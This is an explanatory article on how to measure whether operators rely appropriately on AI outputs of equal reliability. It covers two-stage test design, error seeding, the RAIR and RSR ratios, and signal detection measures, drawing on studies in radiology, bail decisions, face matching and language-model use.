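# Differences in how people rely on AI outputs of equal reliability

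## What it means to rely differently on equally reliable outputs

An AI system that assists with decisions might flag a scan, suggest a price or score a defendant's risk, but a member of staff, the operator, usually decides whether to act on that output. Two operators can treat the same outputs quite differently. Suppose an AI system assesses 100 cases and gets 80 right, and two operators review all 100 assessments without knowing which 20 are wrong. One accepts 98 and the other accepts 62. The quality of the outputs can't explain this difference, because both operators saw the same outputs.

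Gaps like this occur in real work. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied radiologists using the same AI tool in one hospital system. Some rejected half of the blood clots the tool flagged and others accepted nearly all of them, though each radiologist read different scans.

Outputs are equally reliable when they are right equally often, but two batches can be equally reliable overall and still contain different kinds of errors. Each might be 80% right, with the errors all false alarms in the first batch and all missed problems in the second. An operator who is good at spotting missed problems would then look better on the second batch. So it sometimes matters whether reliability is equal overall, by type of error or by kind of case. When two operators see identical outputs, it is equal in all these ways.

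### Reliance and trust

Reliance is whether a person follows an output, while trust is their attitude towards the system. Lee and See draw this distinction in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that most later work builds on ("trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior"). They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

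Trust and reliance are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust questionnaire had a correlation of 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) cited hallucinations and weak mathematics as reasons for distrusting AI, but still relied on it heavily. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank client, who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser but see that a particular suggestion is wrong. Lee and See point to operators who trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

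Assessors can't use a trust survey in place of a record of what operators did. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reach the same view in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* after reviewing 22 studies.

Appropriate reliance means following an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right in 75% of cases. They followed right advice in about 54% of all cases and overrode wrong advice in just under 10%, so they relied appropriately a little under two thirds of the time. They followed wrong advice in about 15% of cases and rejected right advice in about 21%, so overriding the AI introduced a mistake more than twice as often as it removed one.

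Counts like these don't reliably measure reliance on the AI, because an operator who "accepts" an output may have reached the same answer without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's, and exclude cases where the two match. This two-stage test yields the two ratios used in later sections, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

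### Where the idea came from

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people work with automation and grouped their findings under four terms now applied to newer AI systems. Use is an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which false alarms commonly cause. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people working alongside it. They also noted that "large individual differences" made it hard to predict who would use automation.

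Lee and See discussed misuse and disuse of automation and asked what appropriate reliance would be. In their examples of misuse, pilots trusted an autopilot and failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of disuse, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See argued that trust should match what the automation can do, because trust guides reliance without completely determining it.

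*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army, defines misuse and disuse against the choice a rational person would make, which is to rely on an aid when doing so brings the better result. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid in that case, and misuse is relying on it when one's own judgement would serve better. The paper also describes an experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Some participants leaned towards manual control and others towards automation, and they rarely changed their minds within a session, even after part of the plant failed.

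### Why an accuracy figure does not settle a single case

An accuracy rate of 80% describes a batch of outputs. An operator who knows only this rate can assign each output the same 80% chance of being right, so the rate is no reason to accept one output and reject another.

If about 20% of the outputs are wrong and the operator has no idea which ones, rejecting 20% of them discards mostly right answers and removes few of the errors. Out of 100 outputs, the 20 rejected will on average include 16 right ones and 4 wrong ones, which leaves 16 of the 20 errors among the accepted outputs.

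The operator needs a cue that varies from case to case, as Mishra and colleagues point out, and the cue also has to carry information about whether the output is right. In their experiment, some participants saw separate AI assessments of each car's photographs and specifications. The researchers arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore carried no information about whether the AI was right, but people treated it as confirmation. When the assessments agreed, participants who saw them overrode 25% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% among those who didn't see them.

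Lee and See define calibration as how well a person's trust corresponds to the system's capability. Resolution is how finely that trust follows differences in capability, and specificity is how far it attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole. An operator who gives every output a four-in-five chance of being right may be perfectly calibrated on average but unable to tell which outputs are wrong.

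Whether such a cue exists depends partly on the kind of error. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern a person could detect, from random errors, which don't. A failure mode is a recognisable kind of case or condition in which the AI tends to be wrong. An operator who knows the failure modes can judge case by case whether to rely on the AI, but when errors are purely random, the operator can only consider whether they or the AI are right more often.

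### When two operators ought to differ

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and operators have no clues to which of its outputs are wrong. An operator who is right 95% of the time alone should keep their own answer whenever it differs from the AI's, while one who is right 60% of the time alone should take the AI's answer. The table shows the results for 100 yes-or-no cases, assuming the operator and the AI make mistakes independently.

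| Out of 100 cases | Operator right 95% alone | Operator right 60% alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76 | 48 |
| Operator right, AI wrong | 19 | 12 |
| Operator wrong, AI right | 4 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 8 |
| Score if the operator always keeps their own answer | 95 | 60 |
| Score if the operator always follows the AI | 80 | 80 |
| Score if the operator picks correctly in every disagreement | 99 | 92 |

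The conclusion doesn't depend on the mistakes being independent, since 95 is better than 80 and 80 is better than 60 however the mistakes overlap. Overlap does matter for the last row, because there is less to gain from choosing well between the operator and the AI if both fail on the same hard cases. Schemmer and colleagues state the general rule that, when errors are random and undetectable, people should always rely on the AI if it performs better on average and never if it performs worse.

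Both operators are behaving sensibly, because neither could have done better without a clue about when the AI was right. Yet under the ordinary definition of appropriate reliance, some of their decisions count as errors. The 60% operator, who follows the AI every time, gives up a right answer for a wrong one in 12 cases, which count as over-reliance. The 95% operator turns down right advice in 4 cases, which count as under-reliance.

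Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition for similar reasons. When a person working with an AI scores worse than the AI alone, it seems natural to say that the person under-relied on it. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition to such results often find that most of the loss comes from over-reliance, meaning that people accepted wrong advice. Guo and colleagues would separate how often a person sides with the AI in a disagreement from discrimination, which is how well the person chooses the disagreements in which to do so.

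The 60% operator shows how the separation works. Suppose this operator sides with the AI in 22 of the 44 disagreements, chosen at random, and so gets 70 cases right on average. If there were clues good enough to settle every disagreement, someone who used them perfectly but still sided with the AI only 22 times would get 82 right, and someone who sided with it whenever the clues warranted would get 92. Of the operator's 22-point shortfall, 12 points come from poor discrimination and 10 from siding with the AI too seldom. Without clues, the best possible score would be 80, and the whole 10-point shortfall would come from siding with the AI too seldom.

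The drawback is having to estimate what an ideal decision-maker could have known, which a workplace can rarely do exactly. The ordinary definition is still the practical way to count outcomes, as long as nobody assumes every case counted was a blunder.

Overriding an algorithm improved some bail judges' decisions and worsened others'. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in a US city who all received recommendations from the same algorithm on whether to release defendants before trial. According to a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and about 10% did better.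 For most judges, the overrides were no better than random. Telling all the judges to override less would probably have improved most judges' decisions but worsened those of the rest.

Dzindolet and colleagues report a plainer failure in a study where students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a soldier was in the picture. An automated detector judged the same slides. Some students then saw figures showing that the detector had done far better than they had, and had to choose whose decisions would determine their reward on ten randomly chosen slides. Although these students were in the position of the 60% operator, 81% chose their own decisions.

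Reliance is faulty when it doesn't fit the person's skill and the case, and the acceptance rate alone can't show whether it does. In the opening example, the operator who accepted 98 outputs did well if they would have been right 60% of the time alone and had no clue to the errors, but badly if they would have been right 95% of the time alone.

### Why an employer should care

The two operators in the opening example accepted 80% of the outputs on average, which matches the AI's accuracy, but each made at least 18 mistakes. There were 20 wrong outputs, and the operator who accepted 98 outputs rejected only 2, so they accepted at least 18 wrong ones. The operator who accepted 62 rejected 38, of which at most 20 were wrong, so they rejected at least 18 correct ones. A manager who saw only the average would probably think the team had judged the AI about right. A warning to be more sceptical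 might help the first operator but would make the second worse.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a trivia tournament where nine teams of experienced players answered questions first alone and then with AI suggestions. Across all teams, players abandoned a right answer for a wrong AI one only 1.7% of the time and failed to take up a right AI answer only 3.9% of the time. But one strong team relied on the AI too little and one weak team relied on it too much, and skill at answering the questions did not predict skill at using the AI. The sample was small, and the teams chose different AI partners, so differences between the AIs may explain some of the variation.

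Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers describe their study of 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses, who rated how worried they were about patients in ten historical intensive-care cases. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when its predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. If misleading predictions are rare, average performance will look good, but the hospital will still have a serious problem when they occur.

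A rising average may also reflect only that people agree with the AI more often, which Raees and Papangelis call merely complying with the system. In the used-car experiment, the group that saw only the AI's overall assessment decided correctly in 61.8% of cases, and the group with the fullest display, including explanations, did so in 66.9%. The second group followed more of the right advice but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%), though the differences in overriding wrong advice across all the groups were not statistically significant. Someone who accepted every output would have been correct in 75% of cases while catching none of the AI's mistakes.

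## Setting up a test in which every operator sees equally reliable outputs

To measure reliance, the tester needs the right answer for each case, the AI's output, and the operator's answers before and after seeing that output. The two-stage test collects all of these. Researchers also call it a judge-advisor system, with the operator as the judge and the AI as the advisor.

### The procedure

1. Choose cases with a known right answer, which has to come from somewhere other than the AI. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, inserted synthetic mines into sonar images of the seafloor, so they knew where every mine was. For the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues had three car experts settle the answers without seeing the AI's advice. Some cases should be hard enough for operators to get wrong alone, because otherwise the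 AI has nothing to correct.
2. Fix the AI's outputs by running the system on every case beforehand and saving the results. A language model can answer the same question differently from one day to the next, and operators who saw different answers would be taking different tests.
3. Match the sets that operators see. If everyone sees the same cases, there is nothing to match. But a programme that tests people twice, or worries about colleagues sharing answers, needs several sets that are equally reliable and equally hard, and should rotate them among operators.
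4. Collect a first answer, with a confidence rating, and don't let the operator go back and change it.
5. Show the AI's output.
6. Collect the final answer and a second confidence rating. Hold back the results until the whole test is over, because feedback along the way would train people during the test.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, show how to create equally reliable sets of outputs. People decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of pairs. One experiment used 120 pairs in three blocks of 40, each with 37 right outputs and 3 wrong ones. The researchers made three versions of the test so that, across versions, every pair appeared under every condition.

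They also told all participants that the model could be wrong, but not how often. Testers can choose what to disclose, but they should tell every operator the same thing.

Operators may click through the test without reading. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to pick out the features that the AI's explanation had highlighted before giving a final answer. Kokje and colleagues added a pair of images showing a man and a woman, which the model labelled a "match", and excluded anyone who failed two or more such checks. An employer should keep the results of people who fail, because someone who accepts such an obviously wrong output may be paying attention but deferring to the AI.

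### Three senses of equal reliability

Two sets of outputs can be equally accurate overall and still require operators to behave differently. In the table, each system assesses 100 cases, of which 20 contain a real problem, and each gets 90 right. All of System A's mistakes are false alarms, and all of System B's are misses.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged as problems | 30 | 10 |
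| Flags that are right | 20 (67%) | 10 (100%) |
| Cases cleared | 70 | 90 |
| Clearances that are right | 70 (100%) | 80 (89%) |
| What the operator should do | Check the flags, accept the clearances | Accept the flags, check the clearances |

Knocton and colleagues tested whether a detector's mix of errors affects people's answers when its accuracy stays the same. Seventy people looked for mines with a detector that was right on 83% of images. It made 6 false alarms and 11 misses in one block of 100 images, and 12 false alarms and 5 misses in another. People who hadn't been told about the change were slightly more willing to report a mine in the block with more false alarms, while people who knew the false-alarm rate answered much the same way in both. Participants averaged 81% and 82% correct in the two blocks, so the shift would not have been visible from their scores alone.

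The size of such effects is hard to predict. The results in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* fit the idea that frequent false alarms make drivers less likely to heed a warning, but some earlier simulator studies found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. Testers should therefore match the mix of errors from the start, because they can't reliably correct for differences afterwards.

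Accuracy can also differ by type of case. Suppose 80 cases are routine and 20 are unusual. System C gets 72 of the routine cases and 18 of the unusual ones right, which is 90% of each. System D gets 78 and 12 right, which is also 90% overall but only 60% of the unusual cases. An operator who gets 75% of the unusual cases right without help, and can't tell which outputs are wrong, should follow System C on those cases but use their own answers instead of System D's.

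To make the sets equally reliable in all three senses, the tester sorts the cases into a grid by kind, by whether there is a real problem, and by whether the AI is right. The tester then puts the same number of cases from each cell into every set.

### Asking for an answer first or showing the advice at once

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants answer before seeing the AI's advice, 4 showed the advice immediately, and some did both. But many workplaces show the advice immediately, and committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice. An earlier face-matching paper, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, pointed to preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. Kokje and colleagues then compared several ways of delaying the advice or showing it selectively.

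In one experiment, 80 people compared pairs of faces and saw the model's answer either immediately or only if they pressed a key. They pressed the key on about 27% of pairs. On pairs the model got right, they did slightly worse than when its answer was always visible, because they had often gone without correct advice. In another experiment, 77 people always saw the model's answer, but for half the pairs they had to ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. When they asked for the score, they followed the model less, which made them less accurate on pairs the model got right. Neither arrangement significantly changed overall accuracy. Kokje and colleagues concluded that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance, but that people then also disregard more correct advice.

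The experiment closest to a two-stage test had more mixed results. In one block, 86 people saw the model's answer immediately. In another, they answered first and saw the model's answer only if it contradicted theirs.

| Share of all decisions | Advice shown at once | Advice shown only after a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right output | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong output after seeing it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
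| Made the model's mistake without seeing its output | Unknown | 1.9% |
| Ended up agreeing with a wrong output | 2.1% | 2.8% |

The over-reliance rates, 2.1% when the advice was visible from the start and 0.9% when people gave a first answer, aren't directly comparable. The 2.1% includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, and the 0.9% leaves them out. With them added back, people who gave a first answer ended up agreeing with wrong outputs more often than when the advice was visible from the start. They also rejected fewer right outputs, so the drawback that Kokje and colleagues describe is clearer in the experiments with optional information. People were still reluctant to give up an answer once they had committed to it, and kept their wrong answer 41% of the time when the model correctly contradicted them.

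The two-stage test is still the better way to compare operators, because the tester needs each operator's first answer to see what the AI's output changed. The output should appear in every case. If it appears only when it contradicts the operator's first answer, people who share the AI's mistake have no reason to think again. Where operators normally see the advice at once, the tester can add one block of cases that shows it immediately and another with no AI. Comparing final answers across the blocks would show whether the two-stage format itself changes how the group performs.

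### How many cases the test needs

Most cases provide little evidence about reliance because the operator and the AI agree. Suppose operators are right 70% of the time alone, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. An operator can resist a wrong output only when the AI is wrong (20% of cases) and the operator's first answer is right (70% of those), or 14% of all cases. Getting 30 such cases therefore requires about 215 cases in total (30 ÷ 0.14). At a minute per case, the test would take more than three and a half hours.

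The tester can shorten the test by seeding errors, which means placing known mistakes among the outputs. If half the outputs are wrong, 35% of cases give the operator a chance to resist a wrong output, and 86 cases are enough. However, the operator would be wrong and the AI right in only about 13 of those cases, too few to judge whether the operator takes good advice.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Cases for 30 chances to resist a wrong output | Cases for 30 chances to take up a right output | Cases for 30 of both |
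|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 215 | 125 | 215 |
| 30% | 143 | 143 | 143 |
| 50% | 86 | 200 | 200 |

A test of both abilities is shortest when the AI is right exactly as often as the operators are when working alone, which here means seeding errors until 30% of its outputs are wrong. Raising the error rate to 50% makes sense only if the tester cares mainly about whether people catch mistakes.

Seeding also changes the reliability that operators experience. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment by Carragher and Hancock in which people adjusted their reliance to a system's accuracy without being told what it was. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which the reliability of a decision aid fell by up to 10% without warning. The 60 participants were more likely to report a failure when the drop was larger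 and when they had monitored the aid for longer. Operators used to an AI that is right 80% of the time would probably notice and become warier if it were suddenly right only half the time.

A test seeded with many errors can still show how operators compare, since they all see the same outputs, but it can't predict how many errors they would catch in normal work. Where possible, the seeded errors should be mistakes the AI made on past cases, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot. Secretly planting errors in live work raises other problems.

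The independence assumption can also lead to a test with too few cases. In the face-matching experiment, people's first answers were right on 89% of the pairs that the model got right but on only 74% of those it got wrong, so people and the model tended to fail on the same pairs. If the operators in the example were right only half the time when the AI was wrong, the test would need 300 cases instead of 215. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) argues that whether assistance improves decisions also depends partly on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's own. A short pilot without AI advice would show which cases people find hard, and therefore how many cases the full test needs.

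Many published experiments are far too short to assess individuals. Each block of the face-matching experiment contained three wrong outputs, so a participant had on average about two chances to resist one. Kokje and colleagues acknowledge that there may have been too few wrong outputs even for some comparisons between groups. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases each, getting 63% right alone and 65% after seeing the AI's advice. Individual changes ranged from a gain of four cases to a loss of two, so a couple of lucky guesses could change a person's standing considerably.

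### When the right answer is disputed or only a proxy

Even a small share of mistakes in the answer key can substantially distort measured over-reliance. In the 215-case test, the AI is right 172 times and wrong 43 times. Suppose each case has a yes-or-no answer and the key is mistaken in 5% of them. About 9 right outputs will then be marked wrong, and about 2 wrong outputs will be marked right. Of the roughly 50 outputs marked wrong, about 9 will actually be right, and an operator who sensibly accepts those 9 will appear to be over-relying. Experts should therefore recheck every case in which the AI and the key disagree, preferably without knowing which answer is the AI's.

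An answer key can also be accurate but measure a different outcome from the one the operator is judging. In *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) point out that AI systems usually predict an easily recorded outcome as a proxy for what the operator cares about. Algorithms often rate young defendants as high-risk because youth is associated with re-arrest, but judges sometimes release them because they also see youth as making a person less culpable. If the key treats re-arrest as the right answer, those judges seem to be under-relying on the algorithm, even though they are considering culpability as well as risk. Similarly, social workers in Allegheny County have reported overriding a tool that predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, partly because they were judging the child's immediate safety.

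Past decisions distort the records in two further ways. If a social worker investigates a high-risk family and prevents abuse, the file shows a good outcome, and a system trained on such files will underestimate the risk to similar families. An operator who correctly intervenes despite a low score may then be marked wrong. Past decisions also leave some outcomes unrecorded. A bank learns whether a borrower defaults only if it approves the loan, so a test built from past loans leaves out everyone the bank turned down.

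Guerdan and colleagues don't estimate how many overrides are sound for these reasons, and an operator who disagrees with a proxy can still be mistaken. But a manager who treats every such override as under-reliance may press staff to follow a tool aimed at the wrong target. Before the test, the people responsible for the work should agree on what counts as a right answer and set aside the cases they can't settle. If a proxy is unavoidable, operators can give a short reason for each override so that the tester can report separately those that reflect a different goal.

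### Text, code and other open-ended work

A two-stage test assumes that the AI gives one answer, which the operator then accepts or rejects. People seldom use language models this way. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a person may keep one paragraph of a draft and reject the next, or be influenced gradually over a long exchange. The alternatives they propose include tracking which parts of an output people keep, checking whether people achieved their goal, planting errors, and measuring how much someone changed the text, known as edit distance. Edit distance is easy to compute but doesn't measure whether the changes improved the text, so a person who polishes the style of a false statement may score as more independent than one who leaves a true statement alone.

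Planting errors in a model's output gives researchers a way to score open-ended work, which has no single right answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people work with a language model set up to make specific mistakes. In one task, participants summarised a 700-word scientific article using a model whose summary contained 11 altered facts. One was that sneezing flushes out cells, rather than particulates. In another task, they planned a trip to Copenhagen using a model that gave 20 false details, such as incorrect admission prices. The researchers instructed the model to stand by its errors if a participant questioned them, and scored each person by the share of planted errors left in the final text.

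This score measures only over-reliance. Someone who ignored the model and wrote everything unaided would score perfectly, even if the result was much worse than the model's draft. A short summary could also score well just by leaving out the passages with errors. A tester can address both problems by counting corrected errors separately from omitted ones and recording how many of a chosen set of correct, important points each participant keeps. Liu and colleagues also told participants to use the model and warned that their pay might be reduced if they didn't, which may have encouraged them to accept more of its text.

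To measure the two-stage ratios directly, a tester has to break the work into separate decisions. For example, a programmer could say whether a function handles an empty file correctly, read the AI's review of that function, and then answer again. This method tests only the judgements the tester thought to ask about, so it works best alongside a longer task with planted errors.

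## Calculating and reading appropriate-reliance ratios

In a two-stage test, the operator's first answer, the AI's output and the operator's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Most measures of reliance divide the count of some of these combinations by the count of others.

Suppose three operators take a test of 200 yes-or-no cases, in which the AI is right on 160 and wrong on 40. Working alone, each operator is right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. Each therefore starts out wrong on 30% of the 160 cases the AI gets right, which gives 48 chances to gain from the AI. Each also starts out right on 70% of the 40 cases the AI gets wrong, which gives 28 chances to resist it. In the other 124 cases, the operator and the AI initially agree.

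| First answer | AI's output | Final answer | What happened | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Agreed, both right | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Agreed, then spoiled a right answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared the AI's mistake | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Shared the AI's mistake, then corrected it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Took up right advice | 42 | 24 | 42 |
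| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected right advice | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted wrong advice | 7 | 25 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave in to wrong advice | 21 | 3 | 7 |
| | | | **Final answers right** | **161 (80.5%)** | **161 (80.5%)** | **175 (87.5%)** |

A and B finish with the same score but have opposite faults. A accepts nearly all the right advice but also three quarters of the wrong advice. B rejects almost all the wrong advice but also half of the right advice. C accepts as much right advice as A and rejects three times as much wrong advice.

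Schemmer and colleagues leave the four agreement rows out of their ratios. Even when an operator makes the same mistake as the AI and then corrects it, the researchers regard the correction as collaboration rather than reliance. A tester should still count these rows, because operators who often change answers the AI has just confirmed may be guessing.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

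The two ratios use the last four rows of the table, where the operator and the AI disagreed:

RAIR = right advice taken up ÷ (right advice taken up + right advice rejected)

RSR = wrong advice resisted ÷ (wrong advice resisted + wrong advice accepted)

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1. On the same cases, the under-reliance rate is 1 − RAIR and the over-reliance rate is 1 − RSR.

| | A | B | C |
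|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 42/48 = 0.88 | 24/48 = 0.50 | 42/48 = 0.88 |
| RSR | 7/28 = 0.25 | 25/28 = 0.89 | 21/28 = 0.75 |
| Disagreements settled correctly | 49/76 = 64% | 49/76 = 64% | 63/76 = 83% |

The bottom row combines all appropriate decisions into one share, so, like final accuracy, it doesn't show the difference between A and B. B follows 18 fewer pieces of right advice than A but rejects 18 more pieces of wrong advice, and the two differences cancel out. They wouldn't if one kind of mistake did more harm than the other. For example, if following wrong advice does five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, A's mistakes do 111 units of harm (21 × 5 + 6) and B's do 39 (3 × 5 + 24).

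How often an operator follows the AI also limits how accurate they can be. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. Their final accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3%, if they override only right advice, to 100%, if they override only wrong advice. The range narrows as people follow the AI more. Operator A's final answers differ from the AI's in 13 of the 200 cases, so A could correct at most 13 of its mistakes and get at most 173 cases right.

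Schemmer and colleagues also propose counting reliance as appropriate if the person with the AI does better than either would alone. A meets this standard, with 161 right answers to the AI's 160, even though A accepted 21 of the 28 wrong outputs that A had a chance to reject. The standard suits a team whose only aim is a higher score, but it is a poor guide to whether someone can catch errors.

The ratios are hardest to compare between operators of different skill. Someone right 95% of the time alone would have only 8 chances to correct a mistake using this AI's advice and 38 chances to reject its wrong advice. Those 8 cases would probably be unusually hard, and even correct advice might look implausible. So two operators can see identical outputs and still have their RAIRs calculated from different cases. When skill varies widely, a tester can compare operators on the cases that both got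 wrong at first, if there are enough of them.

### Several measures with the same name

Raees and Papangelis found no agreed standard for measuring reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. Sixteen reported final accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR and 8 under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and 8 how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. Only two studies tested people who used such systems or worked in the field, so researchers have tried these measures mostly on people doing unfamiliar tasks.

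Raees and Papangelis sort the studies into three approaches. Ten studies used the traditional approach, in which anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer counts as over-relying, even if they had already made the same mistake alone. Another 10 used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The remaining two measured whether the AI changed people's decisions for better or worse, an approach Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view.

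Even a figure labelled "over-reliance" can mean several things:

| How over-reliance is calculated | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs followed ÷ all wrong outputs | 33/40 = 82.5% | 15/40 = 37.5% |
| Right first answers abandoned ÷ chances to resist (1 − RSR) | 21/28 = 75% | 3/28 = 11% |
| Right first answers abandoned ÷ all disagreements | 21/76 = 28% | 3/76 = 4% |
| Wrong outputs followed ÷ all cases | 33/200 = 16.5% | 15/200 = 7.5% |

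Raees and Papangelis give the third formula in their appendix, and Mishra and colleagues applied the fourth to used-car prices. A manager who compared Operator A's 28% in one supplier's report with Operator B's 37.5% in another's would conclude that B over-relied more.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts over-reliance only where the person and the AI disagreed at first. For yes-or-no cases, this gives the same result as 1 − RSR, but the two measures can differ when there are more than two possible answers. A person may then switch from one wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer, which *Adjust for Trust* counts as over-reliance. This switch doesn't affect RSR, which includes only people who started out right.

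The names also vary. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "over-reliance" only for giving up a right answer, but in the dominance view, accepting right advice after a wrong first answer is "beneficial over-reliance". Reporting all eight counts is safest because readers can then calculate any of these measures.

Of the four formulas, 1 − RSR is usually the best for comparing operators. The traditional formula counts against both A and B the 12 mistakes they would have made without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues consider it ethically important to distinguish someone misled by the AI from someone who couldn't have solved the case anyway. But an employer who wants to know how many of the AI's errors get past its staff needs the traditional count, because a mistake that staff would have made anyway does as much damage as any other.

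### Why random switching gives a sum of 1

An operator can get a high RAIR by always following the AI, or a high RSR by always ignoring it. The sum of the two ratios shows whether the operator can tell right advice from wrong.

Suppose an operator switches to the AI's answer in a randomly chosen share *p* of disagreements. When the operator is initially wrong and the AI is right, they switch in a share *p* of cases, so RAIR is *p*. When the operator is initially right and the AI is wrong, they keep their own answer in a share 1 − *p* of cases, so RSR is 1 − *p*. The two ratios sum to 1 for any value of *p*.

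A sum above 1 indicates that the operator can tell right advice from wrong. The sums are 1.13 for A, 1.39 for B and 1.63 for C. The excess over 1 equals the operator's acceptance rate for right advice minus their acceptance rate for wrong advice. Operator A accepts 87.5% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice, a gap of only 12.5 percentage points. A sum below 1 means that the operator accepts wrong advice more often than right advice, as could happen if the AI's mistakes come with unusually convincing explanations. In a short test, the sum can also fall above or below 1 by chance.

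*Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, an earlier paper by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), instead compared each ratio separately with the result of a random decision, and counted reliance as appropriate only if both ratios were higher. If the random decision is a coin toss, the threshold is 0.5. An operator with ratios of 0.51 and 0.51 would pass while barely distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice, and one with 0.90 and 0.45 would fail despite a sum of 1.35. The same paper treats a rise in RAIR with a fall in RSR as more over-reliance. But if RAIR rose from 0.4 to 0.8 while RSR fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the sum would rise from 1.3 to 1.6, so the operator would have become more willing to follow the AI and better at choosing when to.

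The sum also changes how to read the results of Schemmer and colleagues' 2023 experiment. About 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI that was wrong on half of them. Some people saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw which words had influenced it.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| RSR | 0.72 | 0.69 |
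| Sum | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The first group kept their own answer about seven times in ten whether the AI was wrong (an RSR of 0.72) or right (they rejected 70% of the right advice). Someone who could not tell right advice from wrong would do the same, although Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The highlighted words probably helped a little, because the change in accuracy differed significantly between the groups, and merely switching more often would not have raised accuracy with an AI that was right only half the time.

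### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory describes how people pick out a signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, from background noise. It separates sensitivity (how well they tell signal from noise) from bias (how readily they report a signal). *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to disagreements with an AI, treating right advice as the signal. Accepting right advice is a hit, so the hit rate is RAIR. Accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR.

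The usual formulas, which also appear in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

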